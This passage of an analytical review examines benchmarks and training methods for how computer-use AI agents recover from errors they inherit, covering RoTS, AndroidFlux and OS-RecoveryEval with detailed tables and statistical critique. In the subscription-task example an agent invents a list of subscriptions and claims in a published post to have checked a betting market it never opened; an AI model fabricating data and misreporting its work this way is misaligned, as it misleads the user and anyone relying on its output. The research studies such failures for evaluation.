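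These delays make the awareness score harder to interpret. If a mistake only becomes identifiable four steps after it happens, an agent that takes over after one step has no evidence of it yet. A low score at a shallow depth may therefore reflect the test's timing as much as the agent's attention.

### RoTS: growing a tree of failures and repairs

To train agents to recover better, Bu and colleagues developed Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis (RoTS), which generates failures and repairs by replaying runs from chosen points. They prepared 20,000 Ubuntu and Windows tasks that don't overlap with the tests. Three source agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, each attempted every task.

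For each task and agent, the system starts with four ordinary rollouts and arranges them as a tree. Each node is a desktop state, each link is an action, and runs that begin with the same actions share the same initial path. The system can return to any node by replaying the actions that lead to it. A judge model labels each finished run a success or failure, and the tree then grows for 32 rounds. Each round adds one exploration branch and one recovery branch when the tree contains both successes and failures.

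An exploration branch starts from a successful run, at a state where the agent is likely to go wrong. To find such states, the system asks the agent for several possible next actions and has another model, a critic, judge each one. If r is the share of good actions, the state's fragility score is

f = (1 − r) + c × √(ln(V_parent + 1) / (V + 1))

Here V is the number of exploration branches already started from this state, V_parent is the number started from the state before it, and c is 0.25. The first term raises the score of states where the agent tends to choose badly, and the second raises the score of states the system has rarely tried. For example, suppose that only a quarter of the proposed actions are good at each of two states, and that V_parent is 3 for both. If the system has started no branches from one state and three from the other, they score 1.04 and 0.90, so the system picks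 the untried one. The source agent then continues from there without help, so any mistakes are its own, although the system has chosen a state where mistakes are likely.

A recovery branch starts from a failed run. A model called the reflector compares the failed run with neighbouring branches, including what each branch achieved and why it succeeded or failed. It then proposes steps where the run may have gone wrong, with advice and a priority for each. The system chooses one of these steps with a similar formula, replays the run to that step, and has Qwen3-VL-Plus continue with the advice.

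One tree shows how the two kinds of branch work together. In a task about language settings, a run had reached the goal and only needed to stop. On an exploration branch from that state, the agent removed English from the list of languages, which was not part of the task. Two steps after the agent went off course, the reflector advised restoring English. The recovery agent did so and completed the task.

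The finished trees contain many bad steps, even in successful runs, so critic models remove steps that look wrong. Another model picks out the steps in which the agent recognises an earlier mistake and plans a correction. Bu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 steps, a tenth of which were such corrections. Generating the data took 16 days and cost about $48,100.

The larger model, RoTS-32B, passed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, against 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B. That was a strong result for an open model of its size, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 58.1% in the same comparison.

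The small models better indicate whether recovery itself improved. At depth 0, RoTS-7B scored 43.5% and OpenCUA-7B 40.7%. At depth 5, they scored 26.7% and 19.0%, so the gap widened from 2.8 to 7.7 points as the inherited error grew. The comparison isn't entirely even, because OpenCUA-7B was one of the source agents and faced some of its own failures.

### Exploration compared with recovery

Bu and colleagues tested the two kinds of branch separately by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of 100,000 steps, each with the same share of corrections. Branches reuse the start of an earlier run, so 68 runs in a tree use about the same resources as 36 complete rollouts.

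| Runs for each task | Awareness | Success after the error | OSWorld | Passed 4 out of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 separate rollouts | 19.9% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 rollouts, 64 exploration branches | 22.5% | 14.4% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| 4 rollouts, 64 recovery branches | 28.3% | 18.1% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| 4 rollouts, 32 branches of each kind | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Recovery branches account for most of the improvement on GUI-RobustEval. Used alone, they raise the success rate by 6.0 points, while exploration branches alone raise it by 2.3. Recovery branches also do more to raise the share of OSWorld tasks that a model passed in all four of its runs (last column), although the two kinds raise the average OSWorld score about equally.

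Part of the gain from recovery branches could come from training on more output from a stronger model, since Qwen3-VL-Plus generates all the recoveries, including those for failures by the two smaller agents. But that can't easily explain why the last row, with half as many recovery branches as the row above, has a success rate 4 points higher. A more plausible explanation is that exploration uncovers a wider range of failures for the recovery branches to repair.

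Most of the benefit comes from fairly short recoveries. The model scored 12.1% on GUI-RobustEval without any correction steps and 22.1% with corrections from recoveries of every length. When Bu and colleagues kept only corrections from recoveries that finished within five steps of the error state, it scored 20.7%.

Training on too many correction steps lowers performance. Bu and colleagues report that the OSWorld score rose from 17.1% with no correction steps in the training data to 21.4% when they made up 10% of it, then fell to 14.8% at 30%. Even the final models sometimes tried to correct mistakes they hadn't made. In a search for discounted shirts, a RoTS model misidentified a partly loaded page as the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was. GUI-RobustEval has no separate score for such false alarms, but if depth 0 is free of errors, the benchmark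 already contains the cases needed to measure them.

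## Resuming phone tasks before, at and after the first error: AndroidFlux

The doubt over depth 0 in GUI-RobustEval matters because a recovery test needs a control in which the target agent takes over the same run before anything has gone wrong. AndroidFlux (Lim and colleagues, October 2026) was designed with such a control. The target agent can take over a phone task one step before the first error, right after it, or after one further action.

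The tasks come from *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps on an Android phone, where programs check the phone's state at the end of each task. The best agent in 2024 passed 30.6% of the tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that five systems had scores of 100% on the public leaderboard on 9 November 2026. Scores from a clean start therefore no longer separate the best systems, though most single models still fail many tasks.

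### Finding the first error

Six source agents attempted 112 of the tasks, and human experts reviewed all 672 trajectories step by step. For each task, Lim and colleagues looked for a trajectory with an error after its first step and before its last, which gave them 80 human-verified cases. They restored 65 by action replay and 15 from snapshots. Their criteria require the source run to contain an error but don't require it to end in failure.

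In practice, their labelling rules are more forgiving than the formal definition of a first error. Entering a wrong menu doesn't count if the agent can simply leave it, and neither does switching apps to check a fact. The errors that do count fall into three categories:

- Stagnation means repeating an action that has already failed, such as swiping again over a list that doesn't move.
- A direction error is an action that works but leads away from the goal. In one case, 29 October was visible in a calendar and the agent moved on to November.
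- An execution error is the right kind of action with the wrong result, such as entering 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35.

A second set has 312 cases, drawn very unevenly from 21 source agents and labelled by the language model Gemini Flash 3.0. The model reads ten screenshots at a time, along with the actions, and proposes errors. It then checks each proposal against the screen that followed. Compared with human labels, 90.8% of its flags were correct, up from 87.2% before this check, but it found only 50.8% of the errors.

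Lim and colleagues accepted the low second figure because they reasoned that a missed error only loses them a case, whereas a false label puts the takeover in the wrong place. But a missed error can also misplace the takeover. If the detector misses a mistake at step 4 and flags another at step 9, the first eight steps count as correct.

### What each checkpoint isolates

As before, S is a target agent's success rate from a clean start and R its rate after the error. If B is its rate when it takes over one step before the error, the cost of the error splits into two parts:

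C = S − R = (S − B) + (B − R)

The first part is the net loss in performance from inheriting another agent's run while that run is still correct. This loss can be negative, because the target also inherits finished work. The second part is the loss caused by the mistake itself.

For the checkpoint after the error, the system adds one recovery action before the target takes control. The action is labeled good if it was the first step of another continuation that succeeded, and bad if that continuation failed. The label describes how the continuation ended, so a good action may not have repaired anything. A separate test checks whether reward models, which score an agent's actions, give the better action in a pair the higher score.

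Scores at this last checkpoint look too high beside the others because the researchers dropped 13 of the 65 replayed cases. No continuation had succeeded in those 13, so there was no good action to supply. The small general model Qwen3-VL-8B recovered in 16 cases when left alone, all of them among the remaining 52. That is 30.8% of the 52, compared with 26.9% after a bad action and 36.5% after a good one. Over all 65 cases, its unaided rate is only 24.6%, which makes the bad action appear to have helped.

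The target agent doesn't learn that anything has gone wrong, or that another model took the earlier steps. Lim and colleagues rewrite the history in the target's own format as short, neutral statements of past actions. They remove the stated purposes of those actions and discard any summary that mentions a mistake. An agent that took over the web service this way would read that it had reinstalled a driver, but not that it had blamed the database. The rewriting removes one likely cause of the context pollution that Letta described, though it may also remove useful notes.

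### Recovery beside clean-start success

The table shows how many of the 80 human-verified tasks each of six systems passed from each starting point. The GUI-Owl models are open models specialised for operating screens, and the Gemini and Qwen models are general-purpose. MobileRun is a framework that runs Gemini Flash 3.0 as several cooperating agents. All the scores are from 2026.

| System | From a clean start | From the first error |
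|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43 (53.75%) | 21 (26.25%) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 45 (56.25%) | 32 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 (55%) | 40 (50%) |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 41 (51.25%) | 43 (53.75%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14 (17.5%) | 25 (31.25%) |
| MobileRun | 63 (78.75%) | 54 (67.5%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery correlates only partially with clean-start success. Across the 34 systems they list, the correlation is about 0.8, which is fairly strong. A clean-start score roughly predicts a system's recovery, but it's a poor guide among systems with similar scores. Eleven systems passed between 40 and 50 tasks from a clean start, and their recoveries range from 21 to 43.

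GUI-Owl-32B and Gemini Flash 3.8 are at the two ends of that range. If their results are treated as independent samples, Newcombe's method gives a confidence interval of 12 to 41 points for the gap between their recovery rates, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Chance could explain the two tasks that Gemini Flash 3.8 gained from the error state, because when the researchers repeated the recovery test four times with six smaller models, each model's number of recoveries varied by two to seven tasks.

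Eight of the 34 systems did better from the error state than from a clean start. Qwen3.6-27B gained 11 tasks, Qwen3-VL-30B gained ten and UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained nine. These gains are too large to dismiss as noise. They probably occur because the systems inherit finished work, which helps coding agents too. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 continue work begun by the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku passed 65.6% of the tasks this way and 54.6% on its own.

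The setup may exaggerate some of these gains. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B scored 27.6% on the full set of phone tasks, but its developer reports 70.3%. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 23.3%, compared with a reported 54.3%. Something in the harness seems to have lowered both models' scores, and if the problem occurs early in a task, a model resuming an inherited run would start after it.

### The cost of inheriting a correct run

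We can calculate both parts of C directly from the 312-case set because all three scores cover the same cases. FinalRun is a second framework that uses Gemini Flash 3.0. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| System | Clean start (S) | Before the error (B) | After the error (R) | Cost of inheriting (S − B) | Cost of the mistake (B − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 60.6% | 41.3% | 28.2% | 19.2 | 13.1 |
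| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 49.7% | 44.2% | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43.3% | 51.6% | 44.6% | −8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% | 0.3 | −3.2 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| FinalRun | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% | 25.0 | 4.2 |

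GUI-Owl-32B loses 32 points in total, 19 of them before the labelled mistake. A researcher who had only the clean-start and error scores would attribute the whole loss to the mistake. Gemma-4-31B gains 8 points from the inherited steps and loses 7 to the mistake, so its total change of about one point hides its difficulty with errors.

These figures are rough. The 312 cases cover only 104 tasks, and the clean-start column uses a single run of each task for every case built on it. The detector may also have missed errors in the supposedly correct part of a run, which would make inheriting that part look more harmful than it is. But missed errors can't be the whole explanation. In the 65 replayed cases that people checked, GUI-Owl-32B still passed only 35.4% when it resumed one step before the error.

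A correct run may be a burden because it brings the target to a point where another agent is about to go wrong, by a route the target might not have chosen. The inherited history may also be a burden. Ganz and colleagues tested the effect of history on coding tasks by keeping the first agent's file edits and either passing on or deleting its conversation. When a strong model took over from a weak one, deleting the conversation raised success from 69.2% to 72.4% for a pair of Claude models and from 67.5% to 79.7% for a pair of GPT models. When a weak model took over from a strong one, deleting it lowered success by about five percentage points in both pairs.

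That pattern fits Letta's finding that the full history hurt, since all five of Letta's target models took over from the much weaker gpt-4o-mini. AndroidFlux did not test targets that received the phone without the history, so its results can't show how much of the 19 points comes from the history.

### Whose mistakes are easiest to repair

Lim and colleagues also had the six source agents take over from one another in the 65 replayed cases. The numbers in brackets are the cases each source supplied, the other cells give the number the target recovered, and self-takeovers are in bold.

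| Target agent | Mobile-Agent-v3-32B (10) | Gemini Flash 3.0 (17) | GUI-Owl-32B (10) | MAI-UI-8B (9) | Qwen3-VL-2B (10) | Qwen3-VL-4B (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | **3** | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 1 | **9** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 2 | 7 | **1** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2 | 9 | 3 | **3** | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
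| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | **0** |

With only nine to seventeen cases per source, the recovery rates in individual cells are imprecise. By Wilson's formula, three recoveries in nine cases are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 65%. The column totals are more reliable because they pool all six agents. Together, the agents recovered in 54 of 102 attempts from Gemini Flash 3.0's errors, but in only one of 60 from Qwen3-VL-2B's.

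Only Mobile-Agent-v3-32B repaired its own errors better than the other five agents did. Lim and colleagues suggest that the states in which an agent goes wrong may not be the ones it is best equipped to repair. A simpler reading is that Mobile-Agent-v3-32B is the strongest of the six. It is best or joint best in every column, so the other agents had little chance of doing best on their own errors.

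The agents recovered from their own errors 16 times in 65 attempts (24.6%) and from each other's 83 times in 325 (25.5%). Multiplying each agent's row total by its column total and dividing by the table's 99 recoveries adjusts for strong agents and easy sources. Summed over the six agents, this predicts about 17 self-recoveries, close to the observed 16, so the matrix shows no sign that agents are worse at repairing their own errors.

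There was reason to expect they would be. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 chat models the same wrong statement, either in the user's message or as part of their own answer. On average, the models corrected it 64.5% less often when it appeared in their own answer. But AndroidFlux presents every history as the target's own past actions, so the matrix can't show this kind of effect. It can only show whether a model is bad at repairing the sort of mistake it tends to make.

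The type of error does seem to matter. Execution errors make up 41% to 45% of the cases from Gemini Flash 3.0, MAI-UI-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and 18% to 27% of those from the other three sources. When Lim and colleagues tested agents other than these six, cases from the first three sources were the easiest for general models, specialised models and frameworks alike. Qwen3-VL-2B, the hardest source, had direction errors in half of its cases and the highest share of stagnation.

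An execution error leaves the plan intact, so the next agent can often just redo the step. After a direction error, the agent first has to notice that the route is wrong. This matches what Bu and colleagues found on desktops.

The type of error can't explain all of the difference in recovery rates. Gemini Flash 3.0 has a slightly smaller share of execution errors than MAI-UI-8B or Qwen3-VL-4B, yet agents repaired its errors much more often. Each source also supplied different tasks, so Gemini's cases may have been easier. Recovery rates for each error category would largely show how much the type of error matters, but Lim and colleagues report only how common each category is.

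### Going back a step or supplying an action

Someone who wants to rescue a failing agent could undo the mistake and let the agent try again, or leave the mistake in place and supply the next action. Lim and colleagues measure the value of undoing the mistake as B − R, and the value of supplying an action as the success rate after a good action minus the rate after a bad one. The table groups the 312 cases by how many steps the source agent took before its error and shows both values in percentage points, averaged over 18 target agents.

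| Steps before the error | Cases | Gain from going back | Gain from a good action over a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

Going back helps most after early errors, and the choice of action matters more after later ones. The balance shifts by 12.22 points in favour of supplying an action between the first and last rows (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8). The researchers computed this interval by repeatedly drawing whole cases at random, with all 18 agents' results for each, and recalculating the shift.

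The interval supports the shift, but not the stronger claim that supplying an action is the better remedy for late errors. In the last row, supplying an action has an advantage of only 2.44 points, with no interval of its own. The comparison also overstates that advantage, because an agent left to itself would not always choose the bad action. A fairer baseline would be the same agent continuing unaided from the error.

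Lim and colleagues attribute the shift to the length of the history. An early mistake comes after only a few steps, so trying again takes little work, while an agent far into a long run most needs the one action that gets it back on track. The labels could also explain the shift, because a long run gives the detector more chances to miss an earlier error, and going back one step would leave that error in place.

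Stagnation accounts for 47% of the 312 cases. The annotation rules place the error where the repetition is already clear, so going back one step returns the agent to the same stuck screen. Stagnation is probably more common late in a run, which would reduce the benefit of going back from late errors. The effect is also weakest in source runs of 17 steps or more, where long histories should matter most. The shift in those runs is 3.3 points, with an interval of −9.9 to 18.0.

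### The effect of a framework

Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of the human-verified cases on its own and in 67.5% inside MobileRun. According to Mobilerun's documentation, a manager agent plans the task and breaks it into subgoals, an executor carries them out, and all the agents share a record of actions, errors and progress. Lim and colleagues take the difference in recovery rates as evidence that recovery depends on such mechanisms for reflection and replanning, as well as on the model.

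But MobileRun improves clean-start success by almost as much, from 40% to 78.75% on the same tasks. An error lowers success by 12.5 points when the model runs alone and by 11.25 points when it runs inside the framework. On the 312 cases, the loss is larger inside the framework, 13 points compared with 6. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from general skill at operating a phone, much as with Jedi-7B on the desktop.

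The 40-point difference also depends on the baseline. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 41.25% with it off. Using the second figure cuts the difference to about 26 points. MobileRun may also have had better information about the screen. Lim and colleagues cite *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) for the framework, and the agent in that paper reads a text description of the buttons and fields as well as the screenshot.

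Favreau and colleagues removed or replaced parts of a similar phone framework to see which ones mattered when tasks began from a clean start. On 90 of the AndroidWorld tasks, replacing its cooperating agents with a single agent lowered success from 79.4% to 53.3%. Removing the loop detector, a program that warns the agent when it keeps repeating itself, made no measurable difference. Dividing work among agents can evidently produce gains as large as those seen with MobileRun, even when a mechanism built specifically for recovery adds little.

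Frameworks also differ in how well their agents resume tasks. FinalRun uses the same model as MobileRun, but falls from 68.3% to 39.1% on the 312 cases. Nearly all of that drop is already present when it resumes before the error, so its main weakness is continuing a run it didn't start.

### Explicit reasoning

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before each action. Lim and colleagues report that this helps recovery only in models trained to reason about graphical interfaces. For six models, they give success rates on the 312 cases both with and without reasoning:

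| Model | Clean start, without | Clean start, with | After the error, without | After the error, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.5% | 23.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% | 29.8% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.2% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.7% | 50.0% | 28.2% | 37.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 51.0% | 44.2% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 62.5% | 67.3% | 36.2% | 44.6% |

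Two of these models don't fit the rule. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, recovers more often with reasoning. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B recovers less often with reasoning, although Lim and colleagues use its larger version as one of two models to show the benefit of interface training.

But in all six models, reasoning raises or lowers the clean-start score and recovery together. It seems to make each model better or worse at phone tasks in general, and recovery changes as a result. The other model they cite as evidence that interface training helps is GPT-5.6 Terra, whose score on the human-verified cases rose from 27.5% to 45% with reasoning. They don't give its clean-start score without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the improvement was specific to recovery.

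## Long desktop workflows in which errors surface late: OS-RecoveryEval

In GUI-RobustEval and AndroidFlux, the target agent takes control at most a few steps after the mistake. In office work, the gap between a mistake and its consequences can be much longer. For example, an agent may copy a wrong figure into a document and not reopen the document for fifty steps. In late 2026, Hu and colleagues published OS-RecoveryEval, in which the target agent takes control up to 25 steps after the root-cause step.

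### 184 tasks, 619 failures and 2,250 takeover states

The tasks come from *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), where an agent works as a personal assistant on a Linux desktop. The desktop has 17 imitation web applications, including a bank, an airline and a professional network, all holding the records of one fictional user. For example, a trip he has booked has matching entries in the bank, calendar and mailbox. About two-thirds of the tasks involve several applications.

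Six models each attempted all 184 tasks three times. Hu and colleagues kept a failure only if the model had failed the task on all three attempts, which left 619 failures. Human annotators marked the root-cause step, the type of error and the step at which the failure became apparent.

The researchers then replayed each run to depths 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, assuming that the same actions always rebuild the same state. Even the cases at depth 0 contain the error. A run is included at a given depth only if it continued that long before the failure became apparent, so the number of cases falls from 619 at depth 0 to 180 at depth 25. In the main tests, each model continues from its own failures with a fresh allowance of steps.

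A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges whether each run meets every criterion. On a sample of 245 runs, Terra and the human judges each marked 29 as passing, but they agreed on only 22 of these. Terra's overall pass rate is therefore about right, but a count of two or three recoveries could easily be wrong.

### A mistake that surfaces fifty steps later

In one of the tasks, the user wants to cut back on subscriptions. The agent has to find every recurring charge in his bank account and write a memo listing the three or four most expensive. It then has to post a self-mocking update on LockedIn, the professional network, which also mentions how many positions he holds on a betting market. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, failed this task as follows:

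| Step | Application | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bank | Saw a page listing seven automatic payments but opened none of them |
| 14 | Bank | Looked only at the user's investments, decided it had dealt with the recurring charges, and left (root cause) |
| 32 | Word processor | Wrote down four subscriptions with prices, including Netflix and a gym, none of which exists in any application |
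| 54 | Word processor | Saved the memo |
| 63 | LockedIn | Copied the invented list into a post and said it had checked the betting market, which it had never opened |
| 64 | LockedIn | Published the post |

The annotators judged that the failure first became identifiable at step 64, fifty steps after the root cause. Until then, the screen showed an ordinary memo and draft. To repair the damage, an agent would have to go back to the bank, read the seven payments and rewrite the memo. It could correct the post only after it was published. If it edited only the post, the false memo would stay on the disk. Hu and colleagues call this symptom patching, which means fixing the visible result without returning to the error that produced it.

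Long delays like this before an error surfaces are common in the set. The median delay is 17 steps, and 60% of the errors surfaced only at the last step of the run.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Hu and colleagues restored each takeover state three times, changing only the prompt. The no-hint prompt instructs the agent to continue and complete the task. The error notice adds that an earlier step contains an error that made the task fail. The location hint also gives the step number, the application and the type of error, but not the correction.

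An agent with no hint has to notice the error, find where it happened and repair it. The error notice removes the first step, and the location hint removes the second. The table shows how often each model recovered, pooled over all six depths. "Noticed" is the share of unhinted runs in which the agent wrote that something had gone wrong earlier.

| Agent | Clean start | Takeover states | Noticed | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, error notice | Recovered, location hint |
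|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 69 | 37.7% | 15 (21.7%) | 19 (27.5%) | 29 (42.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 139 | 33.1% | 33 (23.7%) | 42 (30.2%) | 57 (41.0%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 175 | 30.9% | 21 (12.0%) | 32 (18.3%) | 55 (31.4%) |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 613 | 28.1% | 28 (4.6%) | 39 (6.4%) | 57 (9.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 571 | 19.8% | 2 (0.4%) | 7 (1.2%) | 16 (2.8%) |
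| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 683 | 20.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 6 (0.9%) | 12 (1.8%) |
| All | – | 2,250 | – | 102 (4.5%) | 145 (6.4%) | 226 (10.0%) |

The two best models recover unaided from fewer than a quarter of their own failures, and the three smaller open-weight models from at most 4.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The clean-start scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the original tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT 5.5 passed 29.3% of the same tasks, with half as many steps and a different judge. At that rate it would have failed about 130 tasks, but it supplied only 27 failures to OS-RecoveryEval.

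Differences in how often models notice problems explain little of the gap in recovery between strong and weak models. EvoCUA-32B noticed a problem in 28% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 33%, but Claude recovered five times as often.

To compare the value of the two hints, Hu and colleagues divide the gain from the error notice by the gain from the location hint. With the pooled counts, this localization ratio is

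(145 − 102) / (226 − 102) = 43 / 124 ≈ 34.7%

About a third of the improvement appears once the agent knows that an error exists, and the other two-thirds only when it also knows where to look. Hu and colleagues conclude that locating the error is the main difficulty in diagnosis. The 34.7% is strictly a ratio of net gains, though they describe it as the share of hint-recoverable states that a warning rescues. The two can differ because an agent can recover from a state without a hint and fail from it with one. The ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 57% if the runs are treated as independent. The ratios for individual models all lie between 28.6% and 37.9%, but some are based on very few recoveries; OpenCUA-72B's is 3 divided by 9.

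The location hint depends on the annotators finding the right step, which is hard in a long run. In the subscription task, someone could reasonably blame step 4, where the agent ignored the payments, or step 32, where it invented the list. Hu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether a run had passed, but they don't report how often the annotators chose the same root-cause step.

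Other studies give very different figures for how often annotators agree on a step. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators chose the same step in 85.8% of 204 failed desktop runs, although they worked from a diagnosis proposed by a program. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose runs average 156 recorded steps, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Runs in OS-RecoveryEval average about 60 steps. If some of its labels are off by a similar distance, the hint sends the agent to the wrong place and the takeover depth is also wrong.

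### Why most agents fail even with the location

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) showed in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that language models were poor at finding mistakes in written reasoning but did better when given the location. This suggested that finding the mistake was the main difficulty. On a desktop, the agent must also change the files and records that the mistake has already affected. Even with the error's location, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 fail in 58% to 69% of their takeover states.

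This may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. In a separate experiment in *CUADebug*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resumed 144 of its own failed runs one step before the root cause. It completed 13.9% of them when given only the history, and 31.9% when also given a human's diagnosis and suggested correction. Even with that help, and with no damage from that error to undo, it failed more than two-thirds of the time.

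In OS-RecoveryEval, 1,539 of the takeover states involve an error that began in one application and has spread to at least one other. Hu and colleagues recorded whether the agent ever went back to the application where the error began:

| | No hint | Error notice | Location hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the source application | 33.0% | 39.0% | 93.0% |
| Completed the task | 3.4% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
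| Completed the task, among runs that returned | 10.2% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

Without a hint, agents never went back in 67% of these runs, and none of those runs succeeded. Hu and colleagues count them all as symptom patching, but the measurement shows only that the agent didn't go back. Agents rarely notice inherited errors, so many probably continued the task without trying to patch anything.

With the location hint, nearly every agent returns to the right application, but only about one in ten of those then completes the task. Hu and colleagues infer that the hint helps agents get to the source of the error but doesn't make the repair easier. But the groups in the last row aren't quite comparable. Agents that return unprompted may be dealing with more obvious errors, while the hint also brings back agents facing harder ones. If so, the hint may help with the repair more than the flat success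 rate suggests.

Knowing the error's location helps more when the error spreads across more applications. The hint raises recovery from 7.0% to 12.2% when the error stays within one application, and more than triples it, from 2.5% to 8.5%, when the error crosses three or more.

### Which errors each hint helps with

Hu and colleagues sort the root causes into four categories. The last column gives the results at depth 0, where the agents recovered from 48 of the 619 states without a hint, 63 with an error notice and 86 with a location hint.

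| Category | Share of failures | Typical errors | Recovery at depth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Misreading a page, misjudging progress | 13 more with an error notice |
| Termination | 23.5% | Running out of steps, stopping too early | 2 even with a location hint |
| Planning | 21.2% | Inventing data, searching the wrong period | None unaided; 19 more with a location hint than with an error notice |
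| Execution | 19.1% | Clicking the wrong control, mistyping | 33 in every condition |

Execution errors cause fewer than a fifth of the failures but account for more than two-thirds of the unaided recoveries. They are the easiest errors to repair, as in the shorter tasks of Bu and colleagues, and an agent that can fix one does so without being told.

A perception error can persist even when the evidence against it is visible on the screen. In one run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The terminal showed an empty prompt, but the agent treated the command as still running and waited 96 times, until it had no steps left. A warning can help in such cases by prompting the agent to check the screen again.

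Planning errors leave no such contradiction on the screen, and a general warning doesn't show the agent which of its earlier decisions was wrong. That fits the finding that recovery from planning errors benefits most from the location hint.

The termination results are less informative about recovery. More than half of these failures are runs that used up their steps, and it's unclear what an agent should repair when the error given in its hint is that it ran out of steps. A new step budget didn't rescue these runs, which suggests that the tasks were too hard for the agents or that earlier progress had been poor.

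### Does recovery collapse at depth 25?

The agent's window holds 20 screenshots, so the screenshot of the mistake is inside it at depth 15, at its edge at depth 20 and outside it at depth 25. The table shows how many takeover states each agent recovered from without a hint.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 7 of 27 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
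| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 51 | 8 of 31 | 5 of 23 | 3 of 16 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 10 of 59 | 5 of 39 | 3 of 29 | 2 of 22 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 10 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 11 of 149 | 7 of 126 | 5 of 108 | 3 of 92 | 2 of 77 | 0 of 61 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 of 167 | 0 of 126 | 0 of 103 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 37 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 3 of 166 | 0 of 145 | 0 of 124 | 0 of 103 | 0 of 82 | 0 of 63 |
| All | 48 of 619 | 24 of 483 | 16 of 401 | 9 of 320 | 5 of 247 | 0 of 180 |

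Hu and colleagues argue that recovery declines gradually while the screenshot is visible and then collapses when it disappears, so lost visual evidence is probably a key cause. They add that the result holds for the 180 runs that supply a case at both depth 20 and depth 25, which rules out the explanation that the deeper cases simply come from harder runs.

The counts are too small to establish a collapse. Recoveries fell from five at depth 20, by three of the six models, to none at depth 25. The other three models had already fallen to zero by depth 20. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, which account for 100 of the 180 deepest cases, never recovered beyond depth 0, so their results at depth 25 can't reveal any effect of the window. GPT 5.5 accounts for only two cases.

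If those three models had kept their depth-20 success rates, they would have been expected to recover about 3.5 times at depth 25, with about a 3% chance of no recoveries. But the depth-20 rates are based on only five successes. An exact test that allows for this, by comparing the two depths within each model, raises the chance to about 7%. If recovery had instead kept falling at the average pace of the earlier intervals, the chance would be about 8%. Zero successes in 180 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%, which is close to the 2.0% observed at depth 20.

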